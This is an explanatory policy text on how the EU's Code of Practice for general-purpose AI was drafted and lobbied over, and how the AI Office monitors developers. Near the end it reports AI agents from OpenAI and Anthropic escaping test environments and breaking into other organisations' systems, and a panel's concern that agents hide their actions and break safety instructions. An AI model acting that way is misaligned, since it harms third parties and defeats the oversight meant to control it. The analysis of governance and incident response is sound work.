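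One proposal avoids choosing between procedure and results by judging the decision itself. After a serious failure, a public review would examine whether the people responsible had disclosed the evidence, admitted what they did not know, answered warnings in writing and left critics unpunished. Someone who made a reasonable decision that turned out badly would have a defence, but someone who ignored a warning without giving a reason would not. This approach suits rare and irreversible harms because a reviewer can examine a decision before any disaster has happened. However, it still judges procedure, and a company could satisfy every point and be wrong about its model.

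To keep the procedure from turning into ritual, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that any claim to be in control should contain four things:

- a named person with the authority to decide;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so;
- a number that someone else can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a power to stop that somebody has used, or has tested while an independent observer watched, or else an honest statement that neither has happened.

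The tuna programme does fairly well by this standard. Each boat has a named captain and an annual limit, an observer supplies the number, and at least one captain has spent years off the approved list. The supervisors of 2007 had plenty of data and considerable legal powers, but at Bear Stearns they did not use them in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the more recent example of the Swiss financial regulator, which voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. AI developers are at an earlier stage. Some have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Rosenbacke and colleagues found none that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

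## How the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was drafted

The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. Thirteen outside experts wrote the Code between October 2024 and July 2025, drawing on comments from a pool of about 1,000 participants. The Code specifies, among other things, which dangers a developer must look for. Developers could refuse to sign it, which gave them bargaining power that no other participant had.

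### What Article 56 delegates

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and places duties on "providers", the companies that put a model on the EU market. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk", a category that roughly matches frontier AI, to evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Neither article specifies which tests are good enough or lists the risks to test for.

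Article 56 leaves those points to a code of practice, which the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, must get drawn up. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the 27 member states, must aim to ensure that the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and identifies the types of systemic risk. The article does not specify who writes the code. The AI Office "may invite" providers and national authorities to take part, while civil society organisations, academics and other companies "may support the process". The article does not set a comment period or require the drafters to reply to comments.

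The code was due by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could issue common rules for all providers itself. This fallback looks like a penalty default, but a weak one, because the Commission was free to do nothing and nobody knew whether its rules would be stricter than the code. The Commission can also give a code "general validity" through an implementing act, a binding measure on which representatives of the member states vote. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't define "general validity", and suggests that it could make a code binding on companies that never signed.

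A company that signs the Code may use it to show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), officials will then focus on whether the company follows the Code. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act but must show by other means that it meets them, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares its own measures with the Code's. The Code can therefore serve as a benchmark even for companies that do not sign it. These companies can also expect more requests for information.

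Lawyers disagree about how much protection signing the Code gives a company. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* describes a presumption of compliance, whereas the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) finds none. Mishcon de Reya's reading fits the drafts better, since the drafts stated that keeping to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing may still help a company facing a fine, because the Commission takes commitments under a code into account when it sets fines, which can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million.

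### Ten months of drafting

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and gave them until 25 August to apply. It then appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs based on expertise, independence (including no financial interests in the matter), and gender and geographic balance. They included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Participants joined one or more of four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. Participants could comment on the text, but only the chairs and vice-chairs wrote it.

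In each round, the AI Office published a draft, the working groups met online, participants sent written comments, and the chairs held separate workshops with the companies that develop models.

| Text | Published | Written comments due | Days to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27, over the Christmas holidays |
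| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None | None |

The chairs explained their reasoning as they drafted. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed the questions they had not yet answered, such as how to decide whether a risk is systemic. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) added notes on what had changed and why. In one note, the chairs said they had dropped a rule requiring a company's report to the AI Office to match its internal documents. "Some respondents" had warned that company lawyers would then start vetting safety research before staff could carry it out. Readers could judge that argument but could not tell whether it came from a developer or a university.

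The public could see least of the drafting in the four months between the third draft and the final text, when the chairs settled the wording without publishing another draft. Torchio and Goodger (2025) report in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre brief, that experts in the working groups noticed a clear loss of transparency from about the time of the third draft. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies met privately with the Commission and saw late versions of the text that other participants did not.

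The Code appeared ten weeks after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties began to apply. On 1 August 2025, the Commission issued an opinion that the Code was adequate, and the AI Board reached the same conclusion in its own assessment.

The Commission accepted the Code although it contains no performance indicators, which Article 56 calls for "as appropriate". The second draft had included some examples, but most measured paperwork. One was the percentage of commitments for which a company had written down a procedure, with a target of 100 percent. The third draft dropped the indicators. The Commission accepted their absence because the regime was new and the companies differed in capacity, and it encouraged participants to develop indicators later. Losing the target for written procedures did little harm, but the Code started without any common measure like the dolphin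 count in the tuna programme.

### How many took part, and from where

Accounts put the number of participants at either about 1,000 or about 1,400, and the lower figure has better support. The European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation* (2024) reported that almost 1,000 organisations and individuals had asked to join. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September, according to the Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). When the Code came out, the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) put the total at just over 1,000.

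Far fewer people were active. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports that the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft. That is a large response for a two-week deadline, but it suggests that many participants mainly listened.

The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* puts civil society organisations at 11 percent of participants and industry at nearly half. It gives no source for either figure, so both are best treated as rough. "Industry" here includes even companies that build products on other firms' models, and these companies often want developers to disclose more.

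Participants in the drafting never voted, so their numbers mattered little and their influence depended on whether they could talk to the thirteen people writing the text. Google told the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. This was true by headcount, since the AI Office had admitted nearly 400 organisations and just over 30 of them, about 8 percent, were on the list for the developers' workshops.

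### The complaint about access

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl, is the most detailed account of who had that opportunity. Both organisations campaign against corporate lobbying. They drew on confidential lobby papers and interviews with insiders, many of them anonymous. The Commission had not replied to their questions when they published.

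Developers met the chairs in dedicated workshops. Fifteen of the companies invited were American, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI. The other 350 or so organisations attended large online meetings. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office usually took the ten most popular. During the meetings, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or use a chat. Civil society groups asked repeatedly for a workshop of their own and got one only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free expression organisation, said officials told the groups at that workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

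The European Commission was open about the developers' workshops. Its *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified them by saying that developers are the main addressees of the Code, and promised minutes to all participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that the minutes did not arrive. Even if they had, they would have been of limited use for tracing a change in the Code to a company, because the Commission had promised only "high-level" minutes and the workshops ran under Chatham House rules, which forbid attributing a remark to a speaker.

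The dates in the drafts support the complaint about deadlines. Participants had two weeks to respond to the first draft, which contained 22 measures. That is a short time for an organisation with one person on the subject, while a large company can split the text among a policy team. Participants sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. The third draft came nearly a month late, without notice. The European Writers' Council complained to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, about a "rushed procedure".

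The complaint about contractors is harder to assess. The AI Office hired three organisations to help run the process, all with business ties to developers. Microsoft had chosen the French consultancy Wavestone to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot. The Italian consultancy Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, took annual membership fees of €15,000 to €30,000 from large technology companies. Insiders said that the contractors mostly organised meetings but also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. This could matter if a summary left something out, but nobody has shown that one did. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could compromise the contractors.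 Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025.

Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain partly defended the arrangement. He argued that the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society, so opening the process to everyone while giving developers direct access could count as a compromise. He is right about the Act, though it did not oblige the AI Office to invite developers either. Article 56 is firmer about the outcome, requiring the AI Office and the Board to aim to ensure that a code takes "due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties, including affected persons". Meeting developers separately is compatible with that duty, and sensible when they have most of the technical knowledge. It is harder to justify meeting civil society separately only once,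 near the end.

### One provision through four texts

The rule on discrimination is an example of how these arrangements could affect the text. Software that sorts job applicants or assesses welfare claims increasingly uses general-purpose models, so a bias in one model can affect many decisions. The first draft listed six risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic, including "large-scale illegal discrimination", cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

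The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked the drafters to broaden the entry on discrimination by deleting the words "large-scale" and "illegal" (CDT, 2024). It argued that discrimination against a small minority might not count as "large-scale", and that it is unclear how discrimination law applies to these models.

The second draft kept both words but narrowed the entry slightly by excluding deliberate misuse of a model. It also created a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration", which included invasion of privacy and sexual images of children. Torchio and Goodger write that this draft made large-scale discrimination optional, but discrimination was still on the compulsory list. The new category did make it possible to move discrimination off that list later.

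Google and Microsoft then asked for exactly that in papers they sent to member states. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the two companies used identical wording and concluded that they had coordinated. They may instead have copied from a common source, such as a trade association, which would be a milder form of coordination.

The third draft moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risk for potential consideration". A developer would have to examine it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities, and the developer would judge both points first. The drafters' stated reason, quoted in CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), was that other laws deal with discrimination better.

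A credible legal argument supports the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one, whereas helping someone build a biological weapon takes much more capability. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, and the Act's preamble refers to bias and discrimination among the risks that international approaches have identified. CDT argued that the most advanced models make old risks worse because so many products depend on them. The legislature had left the point open, and either reading was defensible.

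A joint letter from civil society groups (CDT, 2025) warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks the developer had selected, so an optional risk could escape independent checks as well. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament told Virkkunen of their "great concern".

The final text partly retreats from the earlier hierarchy by removing the category of optional risks. According to the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI (2025), signatories must list possible risks from several broad types, including risks to fundamental rights, and then decide which are systemic for their model. Four risks remain compulsory for all signatories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination was not restored to that group. Torchio and Goodger welcome the end of the explicit hierarchy but want a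 later revision to add discrimination as a separate type of risk.

A developer must therefore consider discrimination, but it may conclude that the risk is not systemic and do no more under the Code. A duty to follow a procedure has replaced a duty to address a named harm. The next draft included the specific amendment Google and Microsoft had requested, even though CDT had asked for the opposite. The timing does not prove that the companies caused the change, since the drafters may have found the legal argument convincing on their own. Outsiders learned of the companies' request only from a leak, because the AI Office did not publish who had asked for what.

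### Did the drafters exceed their mandate?

Some lawyers object instead that the Code asks too much of developers without a proper legal basis. *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Ebers, 2025), published on Verfassungsblog, made this case against the third draft. A 2012 EU regulation governs how private standards bodies work, but only the loose wording of Article 56 governed the Code. Ebers argued that the process lacked structured rules, input from the European Parliament and oversight by member states, even though the Code would shape how the Commission enforces the Act.

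Ebers also argued that the draft created duties the legislature never adopted. The Act requires developers to test their models, including by attacking them, but it does not require them to bring in outside assessors before release, as the draft did. The draft also required developers to take reasonable steps to stop products built on their models from repeatedly infringing copyright. Ebers disputed the drafters' authority to write such rules, but not that the rules might be reasonable.

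One reply to Ebers is that no company has to sign the Code. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes the Commission's position that the Code helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". A company that thinks the Act requires less than the Code can decline to sign and defend its own methods. The strength of this reply depends on how the AI Office treats such a company. The Code is voluntary in practice if the Office accepts a gap analysis that leaves out external assessment and gives good reasons, but Ebers is right in substance if the Office treats every departure as a probable breach.

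The other reply is that public bodies approved the text. Ebers expected the Commission to use an implementing act, which under EU law cannot add to the legislation it implements. In August 2025 the Commission and the Board only published assessments of adequacy, which do not make the Code binding. This largely resolves the constitutional objection, but it also meant that member states did not hold the formal vote that an implementing act requires. According to MediaLaws, the Commission's opinion mostly did not address the complaints about how the Code was drafted.

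Elected bodies had some part in the process. Parliament had voted for the Act, including Article 56. The chairs presented the first draft to a group of national experts in November 2024, and in December they met the AI Board and a working group of two parliamentary committees. Politicians could ask questions at these meetings, but Parliament could not amend or reject the Code, so the eight members who objected to the change on discrimination could only write a letter.

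The objection to the procedure still stands after both replies. Torchio and Goodger think the Commission mostly managed the process well, but they note that no EU law regulates how to draft a code of practice, and they recommend official guidelines. Rules on access, minutes and minimum comment periods would have answered many of the campaigners' complaints as well as Ebers's. The two sides wanted opposite changes to the text, but both objected that the AI Office could largely decide the procedure as it went along.

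### Who signed, and what refusal could buy

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed in full. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and the European developers Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. An earlier version listed 28. Eight small organisations no longer appear, and one company, AI Studio Delta, has been added.

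Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code set Europe "down the wrong path". xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Apple was on the list for the developers' workshops but has not signed. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company had signed when the Commission published the first names, and the later list includes none of the main Chinese developers.

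From early 2025, the drafters faced the risk that companies would refuse to sign the Code. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. Virkkunen promised in February that the Code would not create "any extra burden", and in April the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the Code. The AI Office needed signatures because a voluntary code would have been almost useless if the largest developers ignored it. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

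Several provisions became weaker over the same months. Under the second draft, developers would have had to carry out copyright checks on data sets they obtained from others. Under the third, they only had to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them. Torchio and Goodger also list the removal of whistleblower protection from the final text. But developers did not get everything they wanted, since the final Code still provides for outside assessment of new models with systemic risk, the measure Ebers had singled out, with an exception for models that are about as safe as one that already complies.

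Because the Code was voluntary, a large developer could have made the project fail by walking out. Campaign groups lacked that leverage, and when Reporters Without Borders walked out, it caused the AI Office only some embarrassment. The Commission could threaten to write common rules itself, but this threat was less convincing because it had just promised industry light-touch regulation. Meta stayed out even though the text had been weakened. It is impossible to know what a binding Code would have contained, since it would also have attracted lobbying and companies might have fought it harder.

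The US government, by contrast, accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Staying out did put companies at a disadvantage, because signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Most large Western developers evidently thought this disadvantage outweighed the burden of complying with the final text.

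### The four questions

1. Who wrote the rule, and with what mandate? Thirteen experts wrote it, and the AI Office chose them. Parliament and the member states had authorized a code in Article 56 but had not decided who should write it or which risks it should cover.
2. What information comes back, and who sees it? During the drafting, everyone could read the three drafts and the chairs' general reasons, but not who had asked for which change. Under the finished Code, developers send their full reports to the AI Office, and the public gets summaries at most.
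3. Who can change the rule, and by what procedure? The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years and can propose updates. Signatories then decide whether to sign the new version, and they may withdraw at any time, so developers can use the threat of refusal again at each revision. Parliament has no vote.
4. Who can impose what consequence, for missed steps or for bad results? The Commission can fine a provider that breaches the Act, whether or not it has signed. Refusing the Code brings closer scrutiny but no penalty. The experts who wrote it answered to the AI Office, which could have rejected their text, and had no further obligation to anyone once it was finished.

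## How the EU monitors developers and revises its rules under the Code

The EU's AI Office supervises frontier AI mainly by reading what developers send it and asking for more. Developers' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, but the Office had no power to investigate or punish them until 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. By early December the European Commission had questioned both companies but announced no findings. Over the same period, the Office and the companies that had signed the Code discussed what parts of it mean.

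### What the AI Office receives

A developer that has signed the Code's safety chapter first writes a safety framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set levels of danger. For each new model with systemic risk, it also writes a model report containing the test results, the safeguards and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer should send the Office this report by the time the model goes on the market, although a developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim version.

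Developers file both documents through EU SEND, a secure system described in the European Commission's instructions for providers. They also use it to report serious incidents and to notify the Office that a model has systemic risk. Companies that have not signed the Code use it to explain how they intend to comply with the Act. No developer needs the Office's permission to release a model, so the Office may discover that a report is weak only when customers are already using the model.

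After developers release a model, Measure 3.5 of the Code requires them to keep looking for signs that it is more dangerous than they had reported, for example by collecting users' feedback and giving outside evaluators access. They must normally update the model reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. ALLAI lists a deadline of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so a developer that monitors its models poorly has longer to report.

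Other people can also inform the Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three channels:

- a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers of AI systems or models;
- a channel for "downstream" companies, which build products on someone else's model and want to report that model's provider;
- a complaint tool, open to anyone, for reporting providers of the AI systems that the Office supervises.

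The public's complaint tool covers AI systems, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model. A member of the public worried about a model that has not yet become a product has no obvious place to complain. The Office treats everything it receives through these channels as confidential.

Requests for information let the Office ask about things nobody has volunteered. It sent the first requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives 29 August, perhaps because the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

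Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, testing by outsiders and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office. The Commission did not name the recipients (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026), so customers and copyright holders could not learn from it which companies it suspected of withholding the summaries.

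### What the Commission can do with a bad answer

The Commission may fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the information is insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give them access. It can then tell the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The higher of the Act's two limits on fines applies (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), so a large developer could be fined up to 3 percent of its turnover. A company can challenge a fine in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

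These powers cover both procedure and results, though unevenly. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches one of its duties, refuses access or ignores an order, and most of the duties concern steps such as testing and reporting. A harmful outcome alone does not lead to a fine, because the Commission must first show that the developer broke a rule. But the power to withdraw a model depends on how dangerous the model is, so the Commission could use it even if the developer's paperwork was in order.

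Checking a developer's claims takes skilled staff. In a written answer to a member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if some staff outside the safety unit already do this work, the Office is probably still far short of that number.

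*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders from November 2026, signed by Pour Demain, two other organisations, two members of Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories objected that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to verify details such as test results and the amount of computing power used. The Commission's right to run its own evaluations partly meets their objection, but only if it has enough staff to run them.

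### Five ways to change the rules

The rules for developers can change through an interpretation, a guideline, a revision of the Code, a delegated act or a new law. Elected representatives have much more say over some of these than others.

| Route | Who takes part | What the public sees | What Parliament can do | What the courts can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation in the Signatory Taskforce | The AI Office and companies that signed the Code | Procedural rules, list of members, reports of meetings | Ask questions | Reject the interpretation if the Commission relies on it in a case |
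| Commission guidelines | The Commission, usually after a consultation | The full text | Ask questions | Reject the Commission's reading in a later case |
| Review of the Code | The AI Office and those it invites; the AI Board assesses the result | The new text, and drafts if the Office publishes them | Ask questions | Review a binding decision based on the Code |
| Delegated act, for example on thresholds | The Commission, after consulting national experts | The full text | Block it, as the member states' governments also can | Annul it |
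| Legislation | The Commission proposes; Parliament and the governments amend and adopt | The proposal, amendments and votes | Amend or reject it | Annul it |

The Signatory Taskforce can affect what developers do without changing the Code's text. The European Commission says that signatories set it up so that companies would apply the Code consistently, and that the AI Office chairs it. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Taskforce discussed monitoring after release, "marginal-risk" clauses and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

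The Office explained how a developer could monitor a model by analysing how people use it, and then include the results in its risk assessment. This added detail to Measure 3.5, which leaves developers a wide choice of methods.

The marginal-risk discussion could matter more. Some developers reserve the right to go ahead with a more dangerous model if a competitor has already released something unsafe, on the grounds that another dangerous model adds little to the existing risk. If every developer could rely on such a clause freely, the least careful company would set the standard for the rest. The Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

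That position is stricter than some developers would probably like, so the companies do not appear to have written their own rules at the meeting. But what counts as "exceptional circumstances" is still largely undecided, and campaign groups have no seat on the Taskforce when signatories discuss it. Copyright holders have no seat either, although the same meeting covered what developers must tell them about web crawlers, the programs that collect text for training. The Office published its report of the meeting on 3 August, so outsiders could read about its position only after the companies had heard it.

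Guidance can also come from a commissioned study. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the rule on who inside a company must manage systemic risk. It distinguishes between owning a risk, overseeing the risk owners, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is sound. Its detailed checklist is not binding, but a cautious compliance department may well treat it as a rule.

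The European Commission can change one of the EU's two compute thresholds for AI models more easily than the other. Under the Commission's guidelines, which it can change without a vote, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train it. The Act itself presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. The Commission is reviewing this second threshold, but it needs a delegated act to amend it. Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, then has three months to object and can extend the period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block the act, so abstentions and absences have the same effect as votes against blocking it.

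Legislation is the most open route and usually the slowest, although Parliament and the governments did amend the AI Act in July 2026.

The Code's review schedule is slow compared with the pace of model releases. The two-year limit means the first scheduled review is due by the summer of 2027. Between the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 and the end of that year, three signatories released six flagship models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3 Pro from Google. At that pace, the three companies would release about 25 between the Code's publication and the review.

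This projection is based on a short period and leaves out cheaper models and all other developers. Several of the six were modest upgrades, so 25 releases would not mean 25 new kinds of danger. But one important change has already come between reviews. According to the November letter, during 2026 the newest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities. The Office can revise the Code early, but otherwise it has to deal with such changes through interpretation, which is quicker and involves fewer people.

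### The panel, the forum and the board

Three bodies advise the AI Office, and none of them can overrule it.

The Scientific Panel, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, consists of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for two years. Its main power is to send the Commission a formal alert when it suspects a model poses a systemic risk. The Commission may then demand information or evaluate the model, but does not have to.

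Governments influenced who could join the scientific panel. Zenner (2025) explains in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the Commission needed the member states' approval for the rules that set up the panel, and that they used this leverage to obtain national quotas. Each member state gets at least one expert if it has a suitable candidate, and 48 of the 60 seats go to people from the EU and four neighbouring countries. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, would have preferred specialists with experience of testing frontier models, wherever they came from. The quotas may give governments more confidence in the panel's advice, but most frontier developers are American, and so are many of the people who have tested their models.

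The panel also overlaps with the group that drafted the Code. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, is a member of the panel, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Experts on frontier AI are scarce, and someone who helped write a rule knows what it was meant to do. But a drafter may be slow to conclude that the rule itself is at fault.

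The Advisory Forum is larger, with 174 members chosen from more than 700 applicants, and includes companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*. Academics, civil society groups and smaller firms also belong. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* adds that several EU agencies, such as those for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, have permanent places. The Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board on matters such as technical standards, but it cannot start an investigation.

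On 16 November 2026 the Forum elected two co-chairs for two years. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office represents non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata represents commercial ones. Dividing the chair gives campaigners a more equal position than they had while the Code was being drafted, when developers had their own workshops from the start. But the Forum only advises, and developers still meet the Office separately in the Taskforce.

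The AI Board, where member states' representatives sit, helps coordinate national authorities and assesses codes. At its tenth meeting, on 18 November, it endorsed new rules under which members will elect a chair for a two-year term. National ministers answer to their own parliaments, so the Board is the body with the clearest link to voters. That link is indirect, though, and the Commission supervises frontier developers.

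### A trial of the system in 2026

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three other organisations during security tests.

Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had briefed them before making their disclosures public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This is a good sign for the system, because the Commission could not yet fine anyone for staying silent.

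Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon in November that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall view of what had happened (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen also said that developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A duty to report an incident within days of becoming aware of it cannot solve that problem. OpenAI, for example, took about two months to understand what its agents' network traffic meant.

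The Commission's response took several months. According to Reporter.gr's *Βρυξέλλες*, a draft agenda for the AI Board's September meeting included a technical briefing on recent incidents. Virkkunen called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October, and the panel helped write questions for the two companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the Commission's requests to October, but Virkkunen said specific questions about the incidents went out on 6 November. The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

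The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the AI Office asked for every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU had been affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The questions about changes and monitoring are good examples of diagnostic monitoring, because the Office was looking for causes and corrections as well as breaches. The question about cases is less encouraging, because the Office had to ask the developers how many times their models had escaped, whereas in the tuna programme an observer on each large boat counted the dolphins.

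The public knows the topics of these questions but not the answers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still studying the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. An investigator can reasonably keep evidence confidential, and four months is not long for a first case under a new law. But several new models can appear in that time, and other developers could use the lessons before releasing theirs.

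The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs and which has no power over the companies, published its diagnosis of the Hugging Face incident much sooner, in a September brief. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. If that is right, a revised Code would need to address training as well as the security of test environments.

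The Commission may have to show that the Act applies before it can punish anyone. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question in October. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers conclude that models still in testing fall outside it. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules will not be applied during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

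The Act's text partly supports each side. The exclusion for testing is broad, and a narrow reading after the event would be hard on companies that had relied on it. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The answer may also depend on whether a tested model was already on the market in some form. If the companies win, the Act will not cover the period when a developer first has a dangerous model and knows least about it.

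Politics will also affect what the Commission does. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and formal investigations could increase the tension, according to Bloomberg. The Commission's heaviest penalties deter developers only if they think it would accept a dispute with Washington to impose them.

### Is the AI Act experimentalist?

Crum (2025) thinks the AI Act is largely experimentalist. Under experimentalist governance, each jurisdiction tries its own approach, watches the others and copies what seems to work. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* contrasts this view of how the Act will influence other countries with the "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt EU rules because the European market is too large to ignore, as many did with the EU's data protection law.

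Crum favours the experimentalist view for two main reasons. First, AI brings fundamental uncertainty, whereas earlier digital laws dealt with fairly familiar problems such as privacy and defamation. Second, the Act is "very procedural" and open-ended, which would make it a poor template for the world but leaves room for lessons from elsewhere. Crum adds that companies may welcome regulation because it makes customers trust their products, and that the AI market may turn out less concentrated than the internet platform market.

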